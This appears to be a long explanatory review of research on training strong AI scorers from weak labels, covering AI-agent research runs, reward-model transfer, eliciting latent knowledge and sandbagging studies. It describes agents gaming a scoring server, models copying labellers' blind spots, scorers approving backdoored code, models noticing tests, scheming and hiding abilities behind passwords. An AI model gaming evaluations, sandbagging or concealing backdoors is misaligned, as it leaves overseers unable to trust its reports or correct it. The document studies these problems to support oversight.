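Two experiments from 2026 combine weak labels with a move from easier training problems to harder test problems. In the coding part of the study by Wen and colleagues, the models train on problems of easy to medium difficulty, and half of the testing uses problems rated medium-hard to very hard. In the mathematics part, the additional test questions come from the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The study is better known for using nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the researchers. They worked in parallel, with a shared forum, and looked for better ways to train a strong student model from a weak teacher.

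The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both open models from Alibaba. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The training data came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and additional tests came from two others. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, in which they worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

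A student with a PGR of 0.97 is nearly as good as one trained on the right labels. But the agents needed the right labels to reach that score, because they relied on a server that held the answers and returned a PGR for their predictions as many times as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. Nobody could build such a server for a task whose answers are unknown. Developers could, however, apply a method that the agents found to the unlabelled task, so the important figures are those that show how well the methods transfer.

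Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results from applying two methods from the chat task to judging mathematical solutions and computer code. Only the methods' settings could be changed. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and its code score was still about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

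That explanation makes sense, and a developer might be able to use it by checking how good the untrained student is at a new task before applying the second method. But that check requires right answers. A developer who had only the figures for chat and mathematics would have thought both methods looked safe to use on code.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the task. The tests on out-of-distribution data missed some of these because the new data contained the same accidental patterns that the methods exploited in the mathematics and coding datasets. Anthropic reports that it found and disqualified these entries. But new data from a similar source is a weaker test than it appears, and Wen and colleagues recommend trying any method the agents find on entirely different datasets.

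The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and data on which responses people find helpful. The best version improved accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But the technical report identifies it as a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If that is right, nobody has reported testing the 0.97 method on a large model.

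The method they did try failed for a fairly clear reason. The method prompts the untrained student to choose the better response, using several wordings and both orders, and takes the strength of its preference as a starting probability. It also estimates how often the teacher is right on each kind of item, then combines the two into a corrected label using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A a 0.9 chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 70 percent of the time on such items, picks B. The odds on A fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1. A still has a probability of 0.79, so the corrected label favors A despite the teacher's choice. If the student gives A only a 0.55 chance, the probability falls to 0.34 and the label remains B.

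On Anthropic's data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, since the model had to answer with a single token and could not reason first. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose the method for its good record and had no right answers to check it against could not have noticed that it was doing almost nothing.

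### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Most weak-to-strong experiments test the student on data from the same source as its training data. Le and colleagues tested reward models on data from other sources. They used three datasets that compare responses by helpfulness and three that compare them by harmlessness. They trained a teacher and student on one dataset, then tested both on the others in the same category without further training. They repeated this with each dataset as the training set, using two families of models.

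Their main measures are how far the student beats its teacher on the dataset it trained on, how far it beats the teacher on a new dataset, and a "net transfer score", which is the gain on the new dataset minus any loss on the original one. For example, a student trained with SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model picks the label, beat its teacher by 9.95 points on a new dataset but scored 15.67 points below it on the original, giving a net transfer score of −5.72.

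The study's strangest figure, the PGR of 1,537.5 percent, belongs to a student that trained with the confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe responses. On that dataset the teacher was right 87.97 percent of the time and the ceiling model 88.05 percent, which left a gap of 0.08 points. The student scored 89.20, or 1.23 points above its teacher, and 1.23 divided by 0.08 is 15.375. The same student's results on the other two datasets were unremarkable:

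| Test data | Weak teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (the training source) | 87.97% | 89.20% | +1.23 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 63.58% | 63.19% | −0.39 |
| RAIL | 81.50% | 83.04% | +1.54 |

Le and colleagues present the −0.39 as a case of negative transfer. The evidence for this is weak, because both accuracies on that dataset varied by about 0.8 points between training runs, and the student did gain on RAIL. The example is more useful for showing that PGR can look impressive even when the student beats its teacher by only about a point on one dataset and not at all on another.

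The averages are stronger evidence. On data from the training source, students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way came within 1.01 points of the ceiling. On new datasets, they were 6.37 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the same dataset. A strong model trained on correct labels from the original source was already 5.22 points short, so Le and colleagues attribute only the remaining 1.15 points to the weak labels.

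Perfect labels on the original dataset would have removed less than a fifth of the shortfall in this study. The rest came from the change of dataset. This is probably the study's most important result for scoring models when the right answers are unknown, because work on weak-to-strong generalization concentrates on mistakes in the labels. Even with perfect labels on short programs, developers could still have a reward model that is noticeably less accurate on long ones.

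The 5.22 points may not apply directly to factual questions, because the datasets differ in what counts as a good response. Anthropic's labels come from people comparing two responses, and those in UltraFeedback come from ratings by GPT-4. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a change in taste, which wouldn't arise when judging whether a program has a backdoor. Le and colleagues say their experiments can't separate these causes.

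They also propose penalizing the student during training if its internal activations move far from those of the original pretrained model. The idea is that pretraining gave the model generally useful features and that training on one narrow dataset damages them. This method had the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons and cut the average shortfall on new data from 6.37 points to 5.45. It failed in some cases. For example, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was slightly better than its teacher on that dataset but 2.61 points worse on Anthropic Helpful, a problem that could not be seen in the HelpSteer3 results. Even the strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels did worse than the teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

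The researchers also used some of the reward models as filters to pick the best of four responses. A model trained on HelpSteer3 with the new penalty judged 72 percent of pairs from UltraFeedback correctly but chose the best of four only 49 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A scorer's top choice can therefore be right less often than its accuracy on pairs would suggest.

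### Learning which labels to trust

Developers could also try to remove the wrong labels before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a small neural network that estimates whether each weak label is correct. The network takes as input the teacher's internal activations at the last token of its answer, not the answer's text, on the theory that a model's activations can reveal a mistake that its stated confidence doesn't. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

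The table shows some of the results as percentages of test questions answered correctly. These students answer questions instead of scoring other models' outputs, but the problem with the labels is the same.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
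| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the first two rows, students trained on trusted labels did about as well as those trained on correct labels. They did only slightly better than students trained on randomly chosen weak labels, because those students also did well. The last row shows a clear failure to close the gap. Across eight teacher-student pairs tested on general knowledge, results with trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those with correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two.

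Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR measures it from the teacher's. The mathematics row shows why this is a good idea. The teacher is right about 4 percent of the time and the untrained student 19 percent, so by the PGR formula the student would have recovered 63 percent of the gap before training on any labels.

In the third row, a student trained on imperfect labels did better than one trained on correct labels. The trust network tends to select easier puzzles, while the student with correct labels trained on a random mixture. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6, nearly the same as with the teacher's moves and well above the 39.9 from random puzzles with official answers. So most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles, and the "correct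 labels" score in this table isn't an upper limit on what the student could learn.

The researchers repeated the process in a chain, with each student becoming the next teacher. In chess, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 48.2 percent this way, compared with 44.1 percent when it learned directly from the smallest teacher. OpenAI's bootstrapping result showed the same pattern, also in chess.

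The method needs correct labels to train the trust network. For general knowledge, they came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and for mathematics, from MATH, a set of competition problems. The network then judged labels for other datasets without seeing any of their right answers. The mathematics experiment is more impressive because the network went from MATH to harder olympiad problems, but only 69 percent of the labels it selected there were correct, compared with 98 percent for general knowledge. In chess, the labelled puzzles came from the same source as the unlabelled ones. The network's estimates became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

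When the right answers are unknown, this method replaces one untested assumption with another. The trust network is also a scorer, so people can measure its accuracy on the labelled source but have to assume it stays accurate on the target. This assumption may well be easier to satisfy, since judging whether a teacher is likely to be wrong could depend less on the subject than answering the question does. The experiments support the assumption for new datasets in the same format but count against it for new formats.

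Uzunoğlu and colleagues do offer a way to control the error rate, but it calls for a small sample of correct labels from the target task. Suppose 400 labels in the sample pass a given level of trust and 12 of them, or 3 percent, turn out to be wrong. A standard inequality adds a margin of

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 400)) ≈ 0.061

so the true error rate at that level is below about 9.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In the researchers' own example, keeping the rate under 10 percent meant discarding about 84 percent of the weak labels. They state plainly that the method has limited use where there is no ground truth at all.

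The trust network also needs access to the teacher's activations. The small models in these experiments stand in for people, but the security reviewers who label the short programs have no activations it could read. Developers would have to estimate each reviewer's reliability from something else, such as the program under review, the written reasons for the verdict, or how often the reviewer has been wrong before.

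## Scorers that learn the labeller's opinion instead of the truth

A scorer trained on the security reviewers' verdicts could learn to predict the reviewers' opinions instead of whether a program is safe. It would then approve a program with a backdoor that the reviewers would have missed, even if the strong model it was built from could have recognized it. This can happen without any deceit, because the training rewards predicting the reviewers' opinions.

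### The diamond in the vault

The standard example is a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system operates a vault containing a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose videos they would approve of.

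Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera, so that the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor must represent this tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report facts like this, which it represents but people can't see.

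The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple situations, where they are sure what happened, and rely on easy-to-hard generalization for the rest. But two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If a robber swaps the diamond without a visible trace, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

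Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* uses the example of a language model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked for an important superintelligent insight, the model replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems, and the questioner thinks this is wonderful.

### Why mistakes in the labels favour the simulator

Suppose the reviewers label 100 short programs and are right about 90. The other 10 each have a backdoor split across several files, and the reviewers mark every one of them as safe. A scorer that always gives the true answer and one that simulates the reviewers would then compare as follows:

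| Scorer | Matches the reviewers' labels | Right about the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Human simulator | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Training uses only the first column. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a truth-teller that is equally confident in every verdict can't get its average penalty below about 0.33, while the simulator's can approach zero. Testing both scorers on more programs labelled by the same reviewers wouldn't help, because the simulator would again get the lower penalty.

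Better labels weaken this incentive but may not be enough. If the reviewers made one predictable mistake in 100, the truth-teller's lowest average penalty would still be 0.06. With no mistakes, the two scorers would be tied, and the result would depend on which one the network learns more easily. Christiano and colleagues regard this tie as the more fundamental obstacle, because they see several promising ways to deal with imperfect labels. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative. They could train another AI system to point out how the person might be wrong, and discard the label if the person becomes unsure. They could recheck the few labels that most influence what the reporter learns.

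The second method would mean warning the security reviewers about split backdoors, so that they leave those 10 programs unlabelled and the scorers tie on the other 90. Christiano and colleagues think people could get the error rate as low as one in a billion on questions they feel sure about. This seems optimistic for security reviews, because the reviewers also felt sure about the 10 programs.

Even then, something has to favour the truth-teller over the human simulator. A preference for simple reporters would do this if translating the predictor's concepts into ours were simpler than imitating a person. It may be, because a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a mapping between a few human concepts and the predictor's. But that mapping becomes more complicated as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If the predictor tracked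 individual atoms, finding "the diamond" among them could be harder than imitating a person. Imitation might also be simpler if the predictor has learned a lot about people, since the reporter could reuse what it has learned.

Better-informed labellers don't guarantee a truthful reporter either. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated the fooled observers would get those cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more careful person, who checks for every trick the operator could think of, would get them right. It would fail only when the AI system found a trick that no person could understand.

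The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals for recognizing a human simulator by how closely it resembles a model known to predict human behaviour. One version trains an auxiliary model to predict what people will do from the reporter's internal activations. But true answers also predict people's beliefs wherever people are right, as the reviewers are on 90 of the 100 programs.

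These arguments show that a human simulator is possible, but they don't show that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that work however capable the models become. Finding out how often ordinary training copies the labeller's mistakes requires experiments.

### Experiments on the pattern of mistakes

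Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of a supervisor's mistakes matters, not just their number. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor classifiers could use only some of the features and the student classifier could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor's verdicts exactly. The student did little better than its supervisors and agreed with them much more often than they were right.

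The researchers then replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random ones. The student trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random mistakes but kept the predictable ones. A scorer trained on the security reviewers' verdicts might similarly avoid their occasional slips but keep their blind spot for split backdoors.

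The team also made several sets of labels for its language tasks, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. In some sets the longest or shortest questions were mislabelled, and in others the questions that the strong ceiling model was least sure of or most confidently right about. The students' results differed enormously between sets. When the longest questions were mislabelled, which is an easy rule to learn, students began to copy the mistakes much sooner than they did with a real weak model's labels. When the mistakes were random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

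In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the weak label to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, those figures correspond to the following accuracies:

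| Training | Original prompts | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 60.0% |
| With the confidence loss | 76% | 60.9% |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average of 0.046 had an uncertainty of 0.108, so the true average may be zero. The test is artificial, since nobody writes the reviewers' verdict into the program, but a model that can easily predict the verdict from the code is in much the same position as one that can read it in the prompt.

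Predictable mistakes are also common outside such tests. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that weak teachers often have systematic biases, such as those linked to demographic groups or data collection. It proposes retraining the student on the items it is most confident about. This could help if the student is less confident where it has copied a bias. Retraining would probably do little about a human simulator, which could be very confident that the programs with split backdoors are safe, because the reviewers always approve them.

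*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for a class of linear students, the supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine the student's accuracy. The student copies the supervisor's mistakes that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

They also construct a case in which no amount of unlabelled data could reveal whether a student beats its teacher. Each item has three features, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 at random. The teacher labels each item 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The correct label is either 0.5u + v or the exact opposite:

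| Correct label | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −0.5u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Both rows have the same items, teacher's labels and student's answers. In the first row, leaving out v loses something the teacher had right, while in the second it removes part of a mistake. Li and Cai show that in linear settings, the number of correct labels needed to tell such cases apart depends on how much of the correct answer remains unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

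### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Some of the OpenAI results make human simulation look less likely. Students with ordinary training did copy their supervisors to some extent. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied more mistakes than they added. But larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because larger students had more capacity to imitate, and all the students were trained to imitate their supervisors without early stopping.

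The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a handful of cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on. For example, suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the student agrees with 55 of those 60 answers, copies 15 of the 40 mistakes and corrects the other 25, it matches 70 labels but gets 80 questions right.

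Much of the theory of weak-to-strong generalization relies on this kind of imperfect copying. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier framework in which students beat their teachers because they are unable to fit the teachers' mistakes. An inequality from 2024, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) develops further, gives a limit on the student's error:

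student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.22. A perfect human simulator has a misfit of zero, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. Developers can't rely on a large misfit alone, because these results often assume that the student can represent the right answers, and a student can also disagree with its teacher by being wrong in new ways.

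Researchers disagree about why the student doesn't copy everything from the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) divides earlier explanations into three groups: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's mistakes. The last two are training choices, so a result that depends on them may not hold for a scorer trained differently.

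The more serious objection to the evidence from larger students is that a small model is a poor stand-in for a person. The students in these experiments had not learned to predict small models during pretraining. Future models will probably have learned a lot about predicting people, so they could easily predict what reviewers would think. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency and warn that it may make today's results look better than they should. Books and forum threads also explain which faults reviewers tend to miss, while pretraining text probably contains much less about which science questions a particular small model gets wrong.

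This reply is a convincing reason not to extrapolate from the experiments, but it is a prediction, not a result. Burns and colleagues suggest testing it by having people who know much less, such as third-graders, supervise the strongest available models. If those models copied the children's mistakes more readily than student models copy small models' mistakes, that would directly support the worry.

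### Misconceptions and pleasing answers

Some older evidence suggests that models reproduce people's mistakes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to bring out common misconceptions. Its best-known result, cited in *Think Before You Lie* (2026), is that larger models were less truthful. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and similar models gave confident wrong answers to a substantial portion of the questions.

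So larger students copied fewer of small models' mistakes, but larger language models repeated more human misconceptions, as one would expect from imitation saliency. The comparison is loose because the TruthfulQA results didn't come from training on weak labels. They also date from 2022 and 2023, so they may not hold for current models. And a model that answered wrongly may have learned the misconception as a fact, without having the right answer available.

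There is less evidence that models please their judges at the expense of accuracy. *The Polite Liar* cites a 2023 study in which evaluators compared chatbot and physician answers to patients' questions and preferred the chatbot's for quality and empathy. The researchers didn't separately check the answers' accuracy. The study shows how easily preference data can leave accuracy out, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was less accurate.

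*The Polite Liar* also describes an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model stated the exact time in Tokyo, then agreed and apologized when the user objected that it had no access to real-time data. The user was right, so a truthful model would have backed down too, and the exchange doesn't show whether this model was flattering the user. Only cases where the judge is wrong can distinguish flattery from truthfulness, and somebody has to know the right answer to recognize those cases.

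### What the theory of feature elicitation proves

The optimistic view is that weak labels only have to point to a concept the strong model already has. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for simple reward models. They represent each prompt and response as a list of d numbers, x, and assume that the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each of K tasks:

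r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction, a set of weights for combining the d numbers into one feature. Suppose one task is judging whether code is secure. The strong model's pretraining has narrowed the security direction down to a space of s dimensions, where s is smaller than d, but hasn't determined it exactly. The weak model is a small network that specializes in security. The strong model generates responses that are mostly relevant to security, the weak model scores them, and the strong model trains on a transformed version of those scores.

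Awano and Suzuki prove that after roughly s^1.5 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, a fixed share of the strong model's security neurons point almost exactly in the right direction. This number depends on s and not on d, so what the model learned in pretraining means it needs fewer examples to find the concept. Under certain conditions, training also preserves the features for the other tasks. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, suitable neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect, and the neurons for the other task stayed close to 1.

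The theorem applies to small two-layer networks with idealized random inputs. It requires the target part of the reward to be an even function, which gives the same value for a feature of +2 as for −2. It covers only the features in the first layer and does not show that the final scores are accurate. These restrictions are normal for this kind of theory, and the theorem goes further than earlier work by following training over many steps.

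Two other conditions matter more for scoring answers that nobody can check. First, the theorem does not guarantee that the strong model's alignment error will be smaller than the weak model's errors. When Awano and Suzuki write that the strong model surpasses the weak one, they mean it learns the target feature while keeping abilities the weak model never had. They don't prove that it corrects the weak model's mistakes about security.

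Second, all of the weak model's neurons must already be aligned with the right direction to within an error on the order of 1/√s, or about 0.09 when s is 128. This assumption rules out the human simulator. Suppose θ stood for "looks safe to the reviewers" instead of "is safe", and the weak model had learned that direction. If the other assumptions held, the same proof would show that the strong model learns the reviewers' opinion just as efficiently.

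## The assumption that the strong model is truthful

A scorer that has learned the reviewers' opinion will pass a backdoor without any deception. A strong model could also recognize the backdoor and still call the program safe, or it could be unable to recognize it. If developers run the million lines of code because the scorer gave them a 0.97 probability of being safe, they are assuming that none of this has happened.

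People often treat this as one assumption, that the model is telling the truth. It is really four claims, and each can be false even if the ones before it are true:

1. The model knows the right answer.
2. Some prompt or some kind of training could bring that knowledge out.
3. Training on the available weak labels points the model to that knowledge and not to something else, such as the labellers' opinion.
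4. The model does not choose to report a different answer.

Developers may ask the model that wrote the code whether it is safe, so the claims apply to the writer as well as to the scorer:

| Claim | How it could fail for the writer | How it could fail for the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the answer | It introduced a flaw by accident | It can't follow a fault across a dozen files |
| The knowledge can be brought out | It no longer has the reasoning behind a choice it made weeks earlier | It has to give a number without working through the code |
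| Weak labels point to the knowledge | Training rewarded explanations that satisfied people | Training rewarded predicting the reviewers' verdicts |
| It does not report something else | It put in a backdoor on purpose and denies it | It recognizes the backdoor and gives a high score anyway |

If the developers give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A more capable model is more likely to know the answer but also better able to hide it, so using one doesn't make every claim more likely to be true.

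A separate scorer is meant to let people evaluate code without trusting the model that wrote it. But Leike proposes building the scorer from the most powerful model available, which is probably that same model. Whatever led the model to hide a backdoor in the code might then also lead the scorer to approve it.

On ordinary language tasks, weak labels seem to bring out much of a large model's knowledge. Burns and colleagues tried putting a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on thousands. This worked poorly with small student models, but with the largest ones it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still. They conclude that the knowledge needed for many of these tasks is fairly easy to elicit. They also suspect that prompting works especially well on tasks that appeared in the pretraining data,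 which cannot include a correct assessment of a new million-line program.

### An honest model can be wrong

Honesty means reporting what one believes to be true, and truthfulness means saying what is true. If the strong model reads the million lines, misses the backdoor and reports that the program is safe, it is honest but not truthful. It can also say something true while lying, for example if it wrongly believes that the program contains a backdoor but says the program is safe because it wants it to run.

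An honest model can therefore still give wrong answers. Burns and colleagues say the strong ceiling intuitively corresponds to everything the strong model knows. In the invented example at the start, the ceiling was 80 percent, so a student that reported everything it knew would still get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Honesty would still be very useful, because an honest model could report that it was unsure about those 20.

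It's less clear what honesty means for a reward model, which outputs a number and makes no statement about the program. If it learned to predict the reviewers' verdicts and predicts them correctly, it is doing what its training rewarded. When it gives a high score to a program with a backdoor the reviewers would miss, that score is not obviously a lie, and even a perfect lie detector might not flag it.

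### Whether base models deceive

OpenAI's plan for aligning superhuman models depends on the assumption that base models, which have only been through pretraining, don't scheme. Burns and colleagues call this "No deceptive alignment in base models", and they expect base models to be "highly intelligent but not highly agentic". They would elicit a base model's abilities while it is still safe and use them to build an aligned model, which might have goals.

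Pretraining gives a good reason to believe this. The model predicts the next word of existing text, and its prediction has no effect on the text that follows, so training does not reward planning ahead. A base model can write convincing dialogue for a schemer because its training text includes such characters, but there is no evident reason for it to continue the scheme from one prompt to the next.

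Developers' assessments of finished models are fairly reassuring too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time, as very low. It reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

The main objection is that the strongest models are no longer base models when people use them. Developers put them through heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks such as programming, which rewards a model for pursuing an objective over many steps. That behavior is much closer to the agency that the OpenAI researchers assumed base models would lack. Developers could still build a scorer from the pretrained weights, and the assumption would then apply to it. But the scorer would lack whatever ability reinforcement learning had added, so it would have to judge a more capable model.

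Current models also have many of the abilities that deception requires. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that leading models can tell when they are being evaluated and behave differently then. The models can also lower their performance to match a weaker system, and they have schemed in scenarios that researchers designed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adds that modern training has not eliminated scheming. These findings are evidence that models can deceive, but only weak evidence that they do so in ordinary use.

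Anthropic's assessments have become slightly less reassuring over time. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes the company's view that the risk from that model was very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. The company also found that Opus 4.8 mentioned more often than its recent predecessors that it might be in a test, though one set of measurements showed the opposite. If a model recognizes tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

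The assumption still looks reasonable for a model that has only been pretrained, but it doesn't extend to a writer or scorer that has had months of reinforcement learning. Developers need other evidence for those models.

### Students that fail where the supervisor is unsure

A student model might do well where its weaker teacher can check it and badly elsewhere. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weak-to-strong deception and tests for it in reward models. Small versions of GPT-2 taught larger models to pick the less harmful of two responses. Each teacher trained on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of responses, then labelled another 4,000 pairs for its student.

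The researchers then trained a second student on the same weak labels plus a competing goal. In one version, the student got an extra reward for favouring the harmful response whenever it already preferred it. In another, it also trained on 4,000 correct comparisons of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. The competing goal made the second student misjudge some pairs that the first had judged correctly.

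The "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that fall on pairs the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing a pair if it gives the right response a probability of at least 0.75 after training on correct labels. If the competing goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them fall on pairs that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.3.

The scores were around 0.2 or higher in every case, and some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher. They were higher with more capable students and less capable teachers. The pattern was the same when students were trained only on which response the teacher preferred, without its probabilities. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student lowered the scores somewhat, but training only on labels that were correct and confident did not.

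Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, which seems too strong because a student that lost accuracy at random would also make some of its new mistakes on those pairs. They partly address this by showing that, as students became stronger, the score grew faster than the share of test pairs that only the strong model knew. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

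For the version with the extra reward, there is a simpler explanation in the training formula. Suppose the weak label gives the harmless response a probability of y. While the student leans towards the harmful response, its training combines the usual penalty with half a penalty for not choosing the harmful one. The probability that minimizes the total is

y / (1 + 0.5)

If y is 0.9, this is 0.6 and training pulls the student back to the harmless side, but if y is 0.6, it is 0.4 and the student stays on the harmful side. The threshold is y = 0.75, which is also the confidence level that defines what the weak model knows. The formula itself therefore tends to preserve mistakes on pairs where the teacher is unsure, even if the student has no insight into what its teacher knows.

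This can't be the whole explanation. The test pairs had no labels in training, so the formula affects them only through similar training pairs, and the researchers found the same pattern with other confidence levels and with the helpfulness data. But any competing goal would probably have the most influence where the teacher's guidance is weakest. So the results are better evidence that training on weak labels can fail to bring out what a student knows than that the student chose to hide it. In a further comparison without a competing goal, Yang and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations, because stronger students may have received more wrong labels on questions they could answer.

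Either explanation is bad news for the developers. The new mistakes fell disproportionately on items where the supervisor was least able to notice them.

### Recovering hidden abilities

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. If a scorer sandbagged on long programs, its verdicts would look like those of a less capable model, and people might conclude that it didn't know the answers. It's hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because some untried prompt might bring it out.

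Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made this measurable in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden ability they knew. A password-locked model answers as well as it can when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers tried to recover the full ability without the password, then compared the result with the model's performance with the password. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

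Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to unlock hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. On explaining faults in code, the models improved quickly but stayed well below their performance with the password, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely.

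Fine-tuning the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and less capable model, recovered only part of their ability. They became more accurate than Llama 7B but often remained far below what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real safety tests. In 2024, for example, Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

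They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs someone to recognize a right answer but not to produce one. It recovered most of the ability on some tasks, but only if the locked model's visible answers included some right ones. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that training had few correct solutions to reward.

The security reviewers' labels on long programs are more like the answers from Llama 7B than like good demonstrations. They might bring out some of the scorer's knowledge, but nobody could tell how much, because there is no password that would reveal all of it for comparison. The researchers similarly conclude that fine-tuning effectively recovers hidden abilities in current models but may be unreliable when those abilities exceed the demonstrators' own.

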